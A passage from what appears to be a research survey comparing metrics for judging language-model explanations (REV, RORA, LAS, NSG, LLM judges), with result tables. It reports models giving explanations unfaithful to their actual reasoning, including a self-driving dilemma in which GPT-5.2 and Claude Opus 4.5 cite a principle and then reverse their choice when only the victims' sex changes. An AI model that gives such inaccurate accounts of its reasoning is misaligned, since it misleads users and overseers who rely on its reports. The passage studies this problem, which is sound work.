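Larger simulators have not solved the problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested four language models with up to 15 billion parameters as simulators. The simulators saw explanations of some of a classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on other texts. The classifier had misclassified half of these test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct class would score 0.5. Given only the task description and class names, simulators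 scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about it. Explanations slightly improved the scores of three simulators and did not improve the fourth's.

Irrelevant explanations sometimes did as well as relevant ones. In a test on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods scored 0.712 on average. Poché and colleagues point out that this could mean that the explanations contained little useful information or that the simulators ignored them.

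Hiding the class names forces a simulator to use the explanations, but it brings leakage back. When "surgeon" became "Class_0", the simulators had to work out what each class stood for. Poché and colleagues added a dummy method that gave the original class name as the explanation for each decision. These explanations contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet the dummy outscored all the real methods of the same type. They recommend including such a dummy in comparisons so that researchers don't mistake a high score for a good explanation.

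### One answer reached for different reasons

A simulator can only check whether an explanation leads to the right answer, even when it makes full use of the explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built pairs of explanations that give the same answer for different reasons. They altered one copy of a language model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy but not to the second.

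They then counted how often various scores were higher for the faithful explanation. The raw simulatability gain, which is not adjusted for leakage, was higher in 1.3% of fact-checking pairs with one model and 7.7% with another, the highest rate on any of their four tasks.

These figures do not show that the gain favoured unfaithful explanations, even though they are below the 50% expected from guessing, because Zaman and Srivastava counted every tie as a failure. Ties are likely because the gain can only be −1, 0 or 1 and both explanations point to "No". When the researchers changed other yes-or-no measures to use the model's probabilities, the results rose sharply, in one case from 0.8% to 82.4%. A finer simulatability score would presumably produce fewer ties too, but it would still provide no basis for preferring Berlin to London. The adjustment in LAS would not help either, since it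 only changes how the gains are averaged.

### The unadjusted score and two tests inside the model

Wiegreffe and colleagues applied their rationale-quality score, the raw gain in predicting the gold label, to human explanations, to a joint model that produced an answer followed by an explanation, and to a model that wrote explanations from the question alone:

| Source of explanations | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
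|---|---|---|---|
| people | 7.77 | 21.26 | 19.09 |
| joint model | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
| question alone | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |

Explanations that came with an answer again did better than those written from the question alone. But the negative scores are hard to interpret because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge, a low score can come from poor explanations or poor answers. The joint model answered only 64.84% of the CoS-E v1.0 questions correctly, so about a third of its explanations accompanied wrong answers and may have pointed away from the gold label. Sun and colleagues, whose generated explanations also scored below zero on this measure, suggested LAS might be more suitable.

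A large network could learn to answer questions and to write plausible explanations as two unrelated skills, so Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests of whether the joint model's explanations were related to its answers. The tests intervene on the model or inspect its internal calculations.

The "robustness equivalence" test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the same process produces the answer and the explanation, both should withstand a little noise and fail when there is too much. On CoS-E v1.0, answer accuracy fell most steeply as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model still chose "have fun" at a variance of 10 and explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it gave no valid answer and wrote that "a hamburger is a hamburger".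 The other two datasets showed a similar pattern.

Rationale quality then rose back towards zero as the noise increased further, because the explanations had become such gibberish that the simulator apparently ignored them and relied on the question.

"Feature importance agreement" tests whether the same input words matter for the model's answer and its explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated how strongly a tiny change to each word would affect the answer, and separately how strongly it would affect the explanation. They then hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most for the answer, retrained the model, and measured the quality of its explanations. They also did the reverse, hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation and measuring the accuracy of the answers. On all three datasets, hiding these words lowered both explanation quality and answer accuracy more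 than hiding random words did.

The joint model therefore passed both tests, which Wiegreffe and colleagues describe as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Failing would have been strong evidence that the answers and explanations were unconnected, whereas passing is weaker evidence that they are connected. This is partly because heavy noise or the loss of key words makes the input hard to understand, which would disrupt even two unrelated skills. Sia and colleagues object that if an explainer's text changes whenever its label changes, it would show a strong association whether or not its explanations were faithful. For example, a model could always write "The answer is" followed by its own answer. Noise that changed its answer would also change its explanation, and the same input words would matter for both.

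## Tests of metrics on deliberately leaky explanations

The simplest way to find out whether a metric rewards empty restatements is to write some and score them. A tester takes explanations known to be good, adds a leak or swaps in an empty sentence, and checks whether the originals score higher than the altered versions. The question and answer stay the same, so differences in score should come from the explanation.

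Jiang and colleagues did this with StrategyQA. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, they compared four explanations:

- the facts: "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses."
- the facts plus the answer: the same sentences followed by "The answer is True."
- a vacuous sentence: "Chuck Norris could ride a horse."
- the answer alone: "The answer is True."

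They expect a good metric to give similar scores to the facts alone and the facts plus the answer, and much lower scores to the other two. The tester has to assume this ranking in advance, and Chan and colleagues assume the opposite.

The same idea works in reverse, by destroying an explanation's content and checking that its score falls. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) does this for explanations made of curves, each showing how a model's output changes with one input feature. Shuffling the values along each curve keeps the effects the same size but removes the link between feature values and effects. A metric that still gave high scores would be measuring something other than the explanation. The paper's own metric passed the test, giving the shuffled curves lower scores.

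### How REV works

Chen and colleagues designed their score, REV, to measure what an explanation adds to a vacuous sentence. Let Y be the label, R the explanation and B the vacuous sentence. In Shannon's terms, they want:

I(Y; R | B) = I(Y; R, B) − I(Y; B)

This is the information about the label in the explanation and the vacuous sentence together, minus the information in the vacuous sentence alone. Nobody can calculate it for ordinary language, because the true probabilities are unknown, so they replace it with V-information, which depends on what a particular kind of model can extract:

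I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

To estimate the two terms, they trained two copies of T5 on human explanations and gold labels. One evaluator, g′, predicts the label from the vacuous sentence b. The other, g, predicts it from b and the explanation r. The score of a single explanation is:

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

Suppose g′ is given the vacuous sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" and assigns "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5. If adding an explanation about cold slowing decay raises the probability to 0.8, the explanation's REV is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 with natural logarithms. Adding a second copy of the vacuous sentence should leave the probability at 0.5, for a score of 0. An explanation that lowers the probability to 0.1 scores −1.61.

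Chen and colleagues used a language model to write the vacuous sentences for common-sense questions. For natural language inference, they filled in templates such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" and had another model paraphrase the results so that the evaluators could not simply learn the templates.

### REV's ranking and the human comparison

On ECQA, REV gave vacuous sentences low scores, while LAS and the raw gain gave them high ones. Chen and colleagues also used REV to compare human explanations with those from three T5 models. One received the correct answer before explaining it, another predicted its own answer and then explained it, and the third generated an explanation before predicting an answer.

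| Source of explanations | ECQA | CoS-E v1.11 | QuaRTz | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.794 | 0.242 | 1.392 | 0.075 |
| model given the correct answer | 0.781 | 0.405 | 1.370 | 0.008 |
| model, answer first | 0.584 | 0.231 | 1.345 | 0.006 |
| model, explanation first | 0.560 | 0.120 | 1.017 | 0.005 |

Crowd workers then judged all four kinds of explanation for 230 ECQA questions, with three workers per explanation. They decided whether each explanation justified the answer. If it did, they rated from 0 to 3 how much information it added beyond the question and answer, and if it did not, it got −1. The average ratings ranked the four kinds in the same order as REV, while LAS and the raw gain reversed the last two.

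This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. People and REV agree only on the order of four averages, and the last two REV scores differ by only 0.024. The study also left out the vacuous sentences, because workers had been trained to recognise such sentences, so it did not test whether people and REV agree about leaks. Workers were told to ignore wrong answers and logical mistakes, so their ratings do not measure soundness.

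REV does have one clear advantage over scores based on accuracy. On 250 explanations that GPT-3 wrote for correct answers, LAS was 0 for 56% and the raw gain was 0 for 60%, often because the simulator could answer the question without the explanation. REV was rarely 0. In 80% of cases, its sign matched people's judgments of whether the explanation supported the answer.

A high REV does not mean the answer is correct. Chen and colleagues scored reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA, an older Google model, wrote before answering common-sense questions. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's reasoning had the higher average REV, 0.99 compared with 0.92. Each model's scores were also similar for right and wrong answers.

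A high score also doesn't mean that the explanation makes sense. When the researchers added noise to a question about doing housework all day, the model answered "backache". Its explanation was that backache means being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line. This explanation scored 1.33, almost the same as the 1.36 for the original one, that housework makes you tired.

### When the baseline already contains the answer

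Jiang and colleagues point out that the vacuous sentence contains the label. If the evaluator can read the answer off that sentence, H_V(Y | B) is close to 0, and almost no uncertainty is left for any explanation to remove. For example, "The ferry sailed" settles whether the ferry sailed, so a report that the wind was light would add nothing. With an ideal reader, every explanation would score 0, whether it was a proof or nonsense.

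REV can therefore give a good explanation a high score only if g′ is still uncertain of the answer when given a sentence that contains it. This happens on common-sense questions because g′ receives the sentence without the question or the options. From the sentence about mushrooms alone, it has to predict whether the answer is "refrigerator", "fresh" or something else. The QuaRTz scores suggest the same thing. Each question has only two options, which can carry at most 0.69 nats (1 bit) of information, yet human explanations scored 1.392. The evaluator must have been uncertain about more than which option was correct.

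An explanation can reduce this kind of uncertainty by drawing attention to the right word, without giving a reason. Chen and colleagues tested 250 knowledge-base sentences that mentioned the answer but had nothing to do with the question. These sentences had an average REV score of 0.26, compared with 1.14 for the human explanations, so REV usually distinguished the two. But for a question about where to put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, nearly as much as the 0.48 for the human explanation, which said that a driveway is near the house and can hold a car.

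Jiang and colleagues found an even simpler way to get a high score by repeating the question. An evaluator given both the question and the vacuous sentence can identify the answer by comparing them. The repeated question scored 0.436, more than the 0.284 they measured for ECQA's human explanations.

Even excellent explanations would probably have scored close to 0 on e-SNLI, because the word "implies" or "contradicts" in the vacuous sentence nearly states the label. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores there to explanations that follow label-specific templates, which may be part of the reason.

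### How RORA removes leaks

Jiang and colleagues again used the question as the baseline. They treat an explanation as having a part that leaks the answer and a part that gives reasons, and try to measure only what the reasons add. Their method, RORA, uses three steps to train the evaluator to ignore the leaky part.

To find words that leak the label, the researchers train a small model to predict the label from the explanation alone. For StrategyQA, they use FastText, which averages numerical representations of the words and largely ignores their order. They calculate how much each word contributes to the model's predictions, average this over the dataset, and flag words above a threshold. In "The answer is True", for example, they would flag "True".

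A T5 model learns to fill in the words flagged as leaking the answer, using the label, the question and the rest of the explanation. It then fills them in for each possible label, but the correct label in the data stays the same. The evaluator therefore trains on both "The answer is True" and "The answer is False" for a question whose answer is true.

**Training an evaluator that does not use it.** The evaluator learns from all the edited versions at once, with a penalty for relying on cues that work in only some of them:

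L = Σ_e [L_e + λ (dL_e/dw)²], with w = 1

Here L_e is the evaluator's error on version e of the dataset, w is a number that multiplies the evaluator's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the evaluator relies on the word "True", it could reduce its error by making its predictions more confident on one version and less confident on the other. The slopes dL_e/dw are then nonzero, so the penalty applies. A cue that works equally well in every version does not create this imbalance.

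The RORA score is the average log-probability that this evaluator assigns to the correct label, minus the average from a model that sees only the question. The test explanations are unedited.

Simply hiding the flagged words would be easier, but the remaining text can reveal them. Hiding "does not" in "This pony does not carry adults" leaves "carry" where one would expect "carries", which suggests a negative. In pilot experiments, models learned to use such clues, much as Jethani and colleagues' predictors learned from the positions of blanks.

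Training on hidden and unhidden versions together does not help either, because an evaluator could use the leak when it is visible and the reasons when it is hidden. Jiang and colleagues show by example that the penalty would allow this. The evaluator has to be trained on explanations in which the leak points to the wrong answer.

### Results on StrategyQA

The table gives the scores for the four kinds of explanation. RORA's basic version uses the language model T5 as its evaluator, and another version uses DeBERTa.

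| Score | Facts | Facts plus answer | Vacuous sentence | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA, T5 | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA, DeBERTa | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| T5 without leak removal | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| raw gain in accuracy | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Without leak removal, the answer alone scored 0.673 nats. This is almost the maximum for a yes-or-no label with even odds, which is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so the question itself evidently did little to help T5 predict the answer. If T5 was 100% accurate once given the answer, the raw gain of 0.406 means it was about 59% accurate with the question alone.

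Only the two versions of RORA gave the intended ranking. Adding the answer to the facts changed the T5 version's score by only 0.004. But the T5 version still scored the answer alone a third as high as the facts, so the leak removal was incomplete. The DeBERTa version did better, scoring the answer alone about a sixteenth as high as the facts. It also scored the facts over three times as high as the T5 version did, as one would expect if a stronger model can draw conclusions that a weaker one can't.

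REV ranked the answer alone highest and the facts lowest. Its two evaluators could probably get most answers from the vacuous sentence, and adding "The answer is True" removed the remaining uncertainty. LAS was undefined for any explanation that included the answer, because its non-leaking group was empty.

RORA also did well on ECQA, where the human explanations scored 1.30, the vacuous sentences 0.325 and the answer alone 0.025. REV also ranked them correctly, at 0.284, 0.013 and −0.010. ECQA is a less demanding test because most of its explanations already give away the answer. Unsurprisingly, adding a sentence such as "The answer is Rio de Janeiro" raised their average RORA score only from 1.30 to 1.33.

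Jiang and colleagues then had four language models explain the correct answers to StrategyQA questions. Crowd workers rated the explanations on Chen et al.'s scale from −1 to 3.

| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human rating | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| RORA, T5 | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| RORA, DeBERTa | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.232 | 0.132 |
| T5 without leak removal | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.102 |
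| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |
| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| raw gain in accuracy | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |

RORA ranks the models in the same order as people did, but so do the raw gain and the score without leak removal. REV's order is nearly the reverse. The comparison therefore shows that RORA is better than REV, but not that removing leaks helped. For individual explanations, RORA had a modest correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, while REV's was 0.05. That comparison did not include the score without leak removal.

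The workers were again told to set aside what they knew about the world. One question was whether the Great Wall of China could connect two baseball teams, the Dodgers and the White Sox. A machine-written explanation gives the wall's length as 1,948 km and places the teams in Los Angeles and Chicago, and its answer is "yes". Those cities are about 2,800 km apart, so a wall of that length would not reach. The answer is correct only because the real wall is much longer. A worker who followed the instructions could still have rated this explanation highly.

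### Whether a small model finds only leaks

RORA is based on the assumption that a small, lightly trained model cannot follow reasoning, so any words it relies on must be leaks. Results on StrategyQA provide some support for this, because removing leaks lowered the score of the human-written facts only from 0.121 to 0.115. Nearly all of their useful content therefore remained.

But StrategyQA is an easy case. Its questions range from horses to baseball, so hardly any factual word predicts "true" across the dataset. Suppose instead that every question is about the ferry and every explanation reports the wind. FastText would learn that "light" means the ferry sailed and "rough" means it did not. RORA would flag both words and produce versions in which the wind was rough but the ferry still sailed. The evaluator would then learn to ignore the wind, and the explanation's score would fall towards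 0, even though the wind is a genuine reason and only a short step of reasoning from the answer.

Jiang and colleagues argue that flagging too many words does little harm, because the editing model usually puts the same words back, but only if those words are not strongly correlated with the label. That condition fails for the wind report and for any dataset in which the same few reasons repeatedly decide the answer. Natural language inference could be a problem too, because "does not imply" may be both a hint at the neutral label and part of the argument. RORA's published tests cover only question answering.

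The small model can also miss leaks. It is not given the question, so it cannot detect when a writer repeats the question's first noun only when the answer is yes. The evaluator is given both the question and the explanation, so it could learn this code and use it to predict every answer.

For the model-written explanations, removing leaks lowered GPT-4's score from 0.501 to 0.283, a drop of 44%. Some of the lost score was probably leakage, since the models had seen the answers and could state them, but some may have been reasoning that happened to use predictable words. Researchers don't know how much of the score should have disappeared, as they do when they plant the leaks themselves.

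RORA's scores also depend on its settings. Lowering the threshold for flagging words from 0.1 to 0.01 brought the score of vacuous sentences down to about 0. Raising the penalty λ from 1 to 20 closed the gap between the scores for the facts alone and the facts plus the answer, but values above 100 pushed every score towards 0. The rankings held over a wide middle range, but someone applying RORA to a new dataset would need planted examples to know whether the settings were right.

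### FRAME and the opposite assumption

Chan and colleagues set out three requirements, or axioms, for a score that measures whether an explanation is consistent with a model's answer:

- Restating the model's answer should score higher than any other explanation.
- Rewording the restatement should barely change its score, but changing its meaning should change the score a lot.
- The restatement's score should not depend on how good the model is at its task.

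They used these axioms to compare four simulators. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a restatement improved each simulator's accuracy and how much that gain changed when they altered the restatement's meaning.

| Simulator | Gain, e-SNLI | Gain, CoS-E v1.0 | Change, e-SNLI | Change, CoS-E v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the task model itself | −7.27 | −34.39 | 12.50 | 26.91 |
| pretrained, learns gold labels | −1.70 | 17.93 | 40.53 | 83.09 |
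| pretrained, learns the model's answers | 9.10 | 18.60 | 5.23 | 15.09 |
| not pretrained, learns the model's answers | 54.77 | 23.83 | 40.83 | 26.21 |

A model cannot usefully simulate itself because it already predicts its own answers perfectly, so an unfamiliar extra sentence can only make its predictions worse. The simulator without pretraining did best on the first and third axioms. For example, across versions of the task model trained on progressively noisier e-SNLI labels, the restatement's score varied by 3% of its average with this simulator, compared with 21% with the pretrained simulator that learned the same model's answers.

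The simulator that learned gold labels did best on the second axiom, at least on CoS-E. No simulator came first on all three axioms. A change of 26 points cancelled the whole gain of the simulator without pretraining. The 83-point change for the simulator that learned gold labels suggests that the altered text misled it.

RORA would fail the first axiom badly, since it scores the answer alone below everything else. But Chan and colleagues measure whether an explanation points to the answer the model gave, while Jiang and colleagues measure how much support it adds, beyond the question itself, for the correct answer. One example is the model that answers that a basketball with a hole in it would no longer be "round", then explains that such a ball loses its air. A consistency score would expose the mismatch, but RORA could give the explanation a good score because it helps a reader reach the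 correct answer, "full of air".

Both sides also agree that a bare restatement is a poor explanation, but they disagree about explanations that give reasons and then state the answer. Under the first axiom, stating the answer should raise the score to the maximum or close to it, whatever the reasons are, while under RORA it should not change the score. RORA's premise is better for judging the reasons, because a score that the final sentence can determine is not evidence about the sentences before it.

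### Newer scores

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, continue the work on consistency. Their starting point is that a faithful explanation can't support an answer and its opposite equally well. GPT-4, for instance, cited a hotel review's positive language both as a reason to think the review was genuine and as a reason to think it was fake. They measure how far an explanation e shifts the odds of the answer a to the question q:

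C(e) = log [P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(not a | q)]

By this measure, 62% to 86% of the explanations that three families of language models wrote about reviews were inconsistent. The measure is useful for catching bad explanations, but it gives a higher score to anything that raises the odds. If the odds start even, a relevant reason that raises them to 9 to 1 scores log 9, or 2.2, while a bare statement of the answer that raises them to 99 to 1 scores 4.6. Zhao and Daumé guard against leakage only in a separate test, in which a second model trains on the explanations but does not see any when it answers.

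Other researchers filter out leaked answers before scoring explanations. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) excludes every explanation of a predicted death in intensive care that contains a term such as "survived" or "expired". This would catch outcomes stated in those terms but miss paraphrases such as "the patient went home". It would also discard an explanation for making the sound point that low blood pressure reduces the chance of survival.

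He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, hide the answers instead. They study explanations for questions about images, each with several possible answers. GPT-4o masks every mention of any option, and another model then estimates how strongly the remaining text implies each one. The "contrastiveness" score is the chosen answer's estimate divided by the sum of the estimates for all the options. Since the second model does not train on the masked explanations, it cannot learn from them to infer the answer from the pattern of masking.

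In one example, a model looked at a photo taken in the afternoon and said that it was noon, citing a clock and the shadows. REV gave the explanation 1.00 and an LAS-style score gave it 0.98. After masking, the text implied "noon" with probability 0.98 but "afternoon" with probability 0.72, so its contrastiveness was only 0.57. He and colleagues also check each visual detail against the image, which is a partial test of soundness. Across three models and three datasets, they compared the average scores of explanations for right and wrong answers:

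| Score (0 to 1) | Average for right answers minus average for wrong ones |
|---|---|
| REV-style informativeness | 0.004 |
| LAS-style support for the answer | 0.100 |
| accuracy of visual details | 0.106 |
| contrastiveness | 0.119 |
| visual accuracy × contrastiveness | 0.161 |

The REV-style score was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is expected because it can reward new support for a wrong answer. The combined score did best, but all the differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o on questions from blind and low-vision users, the combined score was lower for right answers than for wrong ones.

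### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge whether an explanation is good. It can follow an instruction to ignore restatements, and it needs no separate training for each dataset. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) uses such a judge to rate explanations of true and false claims from 1 to 5 on separate scales for agreement with the correct verdict, new knowledge beyond the claim, and readability. A bare verdict could score well on agreement but should score badly on new knowledge. The paper treats good ratings as a sign that its model learned to write "logically sound verification chains", but none of the scales measures logic.

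Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models as judges, using planted explanations. They showed the models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. It was wrong in 96 of 180 cases. The judges could always see the proposed answer, so the risk was that an explanation would persuade them, not that it would leak the answer.

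The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 29.7% when they saw an ordinary written justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments misled them no more often than ordinary ones. Generic filler that looked like an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. They evidently read the explanations and could recognise irrelevant ones, but relevant text supporting a wrong answer misled them.

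The explanations generally made the judges more lenient. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%, and their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hid most of the damage. Two of the commercial judges were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected more wrong answers with ordinary justifications (67.7%) than without them (61.5%). GPT-5.6 Luna also improved, although it was misled on another dataset.

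A judge's verdict also depends on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gave three judges explanations of why a system denied a request. It asked them whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, and how good the explanation was overall. When asked about truth, the judges approved nearly everything. Their ratings barely separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

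The question about changing the facts worked much better. When asked only that question, one judge separated explanations that gave valid advice from the rest with a score of 0.97. On the question about overall quality, the same judge scored 0.94 when it came right after the one about changing the facts, but 0.89 when it was asked alone. Part of the judge's apparent skill at judging quality therefore came from first working out what would happen if the facts were different.

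## Experiments that ask for predictions on new inputs

The judges who assessed denied requests did best when they were asked what would happen if the facts were different. Researchers can ask a similar question about a language model and check the reply by running the model. The simulator sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a related question, called a counterfactual.

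Suppose a model says that the ferry will sail today, and the new question describes the same day but with strong wind. Without an explanation, the simulator has to guess whether the wind matters. The explanation "The ferry will sail because the wind is light" suggests that the model will now say no. The explanation "The answer is yes" doesn't help the simulator here, although it could have produced the maximum gain in the same-input tests behind LAS.

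### Two early versions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, moved to new questions partly to avoid leakage. (They are not the team behind REV.) In their example, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, so a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write ten follow-up questions for each explanation of a StrategyQA answer. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The main score is:

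precision = correct predictions ÷ questions for which the explanation implies an answer

In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. It then denied that pork belly would be hard to find there. On StrategyQA, precision ranged from 77% to 84%. GPT-4's precision was no higher when it reasoned before answering (81.1%) than when it explained its answer afterwards (83.9%). Precision also barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012, compared with 0.388 between different people's plausibility ratings).

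Chen and colleagues had no condition without explanations, so it is hard to say whether 80% is good. Someone who simply knew the correct answers might have predicted GPT-4 about as well. Precision also leaves out every question the explanation does not settle, so an explanation that settles very few can still score high. Readers also had to fill gaps with their own knowledge. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say pigs can use them, but only if the model classes pigs as omnivores.

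A year earlier, Sia and colleagues had built a logical version of the test for natural language inference. Their method finds a relation in the explanation between a term in the premise and a term in the hypothesis, then replaces the hypothesis term with the premise term. Suppose the premise describes a sleeping man, the hypothesis is "The man is running", and the explanation for "contradiction" is that sleeping is not running. The new hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", and the model should answer "entailment" if the explanation is faithful. The score is one minus the distance between the model's prediction and the expected label. This test needs no simulator. The new hypothesis also keeps the old one's sentence structure, so the explanation's label-specific wording should not affect the result.

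Swapping words literally can produce nonsense. If the hypothesis says a boy is outdoors and the explanation says tire swings are usually found outdoors, the result can be "the boy is a tire swing". Sia and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the hypothesis. The method also assumes that the stated relation is enough to explain the label. If the hypothesis had been "The man is running in a red hat" and the man had no hat, the swapped version would still be false, and a model that correctly said so would fail the test. A model that judges both hypotheses correctly and gives a sound explanation of this kind will pass, whether or not the explanation reflects how it reached its answers.

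### Normalized simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds the comparison that Chen and colleagues lacked. Its score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieve:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a simulator's accuracy from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 99% is also nine points but gives an NSG of 0.90. An NSG of 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative value means they misled the simulator.

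The new inputs come from seven existing datasets. Six are tables of people, with a yes-or-no question about each person: whether they have heart disease, have diabetes, will have breast cancer again, will leave their job, earn over $50,000 or will open a bank deposit. The researchers sorted numbers such as ages into bands and matched each record with others that differed in at most two features. Each group of matches had to include records with different correct answers. The researchers then used templates to turn the records into prose.

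This avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at or after 40. But some of the data don't come from real people. The table of employees is synthetic, and the seventh dataset consists of computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars.

With 1,000 pairs from each dataset, the test had 7,000 pairs in total. Eighteen models that were current in January 2026 answered the questions, explained their answers and listed the most important factors. Five language models acted as simulators. Explanations improved average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%:

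| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest) | 65.73% | 69.51% | 11.03% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.62% | 79.68% | 28.38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00% | 81.38% | 28.38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.50% | 82.05% | 34.72% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest) | 70.37% | 81.19% | 36.51% |

NSG varied widely between datasets. It was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. Some errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to estimate the highest NSG that a perfect simulator could reach. For Qwen 3 32B, this was 77.8%, compared with an actual NSG of 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

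A high NSG is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Gemma 3 4B had the highest score but answered only 52.6% of the questions correctly, averaged over the six datasets with known answers. Its explanations helped simulators predict its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Across all models, explanations helped most when the model reported high confidence, yet those answers were right less often (57.3%) than the few given with low confidence (67.8%).

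### How the explanations helped

Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the simulators. Without explanations, they predicted too often that the model would change its answer. When a model had kept its answer, Qwen 3 32B predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it.

An explanation could correct this bias without giving the model's reasons. If models kept their answers in about 65% of pairs, the correction alone would account for Qwen 3 32B's entire gain of 11.9 points. A text that only made the first answer sound firm might then score well. Even simply restating the answer could make a simulator less likely to expect a change.

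Explanations helped stronger simulators less. On a smaller set of pairs, they improved Gemini 3 Flash's score from 79.4% to 84.2%. Even without explanations, it did slightly better than Qwen 3 32B did with them (76.9%), so much of the information that explanations gave the weaker simulator may have been available from the case itself.

### Explanations that misled every simulator

In the paper, an explanation is "highly misleading" if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The definition does not require any simulator to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct an error rather than caused one.

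In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. The car could continue into a barrier and kill four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people outside the vehicle. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle of inaction and then reversed its choice after the swap.

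The stated principle applies equally to both versions, so it cannot explain the reversal. Only the sex of the victims changed, so that is the obvious alternative explanation. But each model answered each version only once, and a model whose answers vary between runs could also have given two different answers by chance.

Other explanations fail by omitting a feature that affected the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000, mainly because she was an executive. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman whose other details were the same. Its explanation for the first prediction discussed the woman's sex, education and age, but not her race or marital status. At least one of those two features evidently mattered, but changing both at once does not show which.

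### Explanations from another model

Any sensible discussion of a case might help a simulator, even if it did not describe the model's own reasons. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. They used the three leading models in each family:

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other families' explanations | Difference (points) |
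|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

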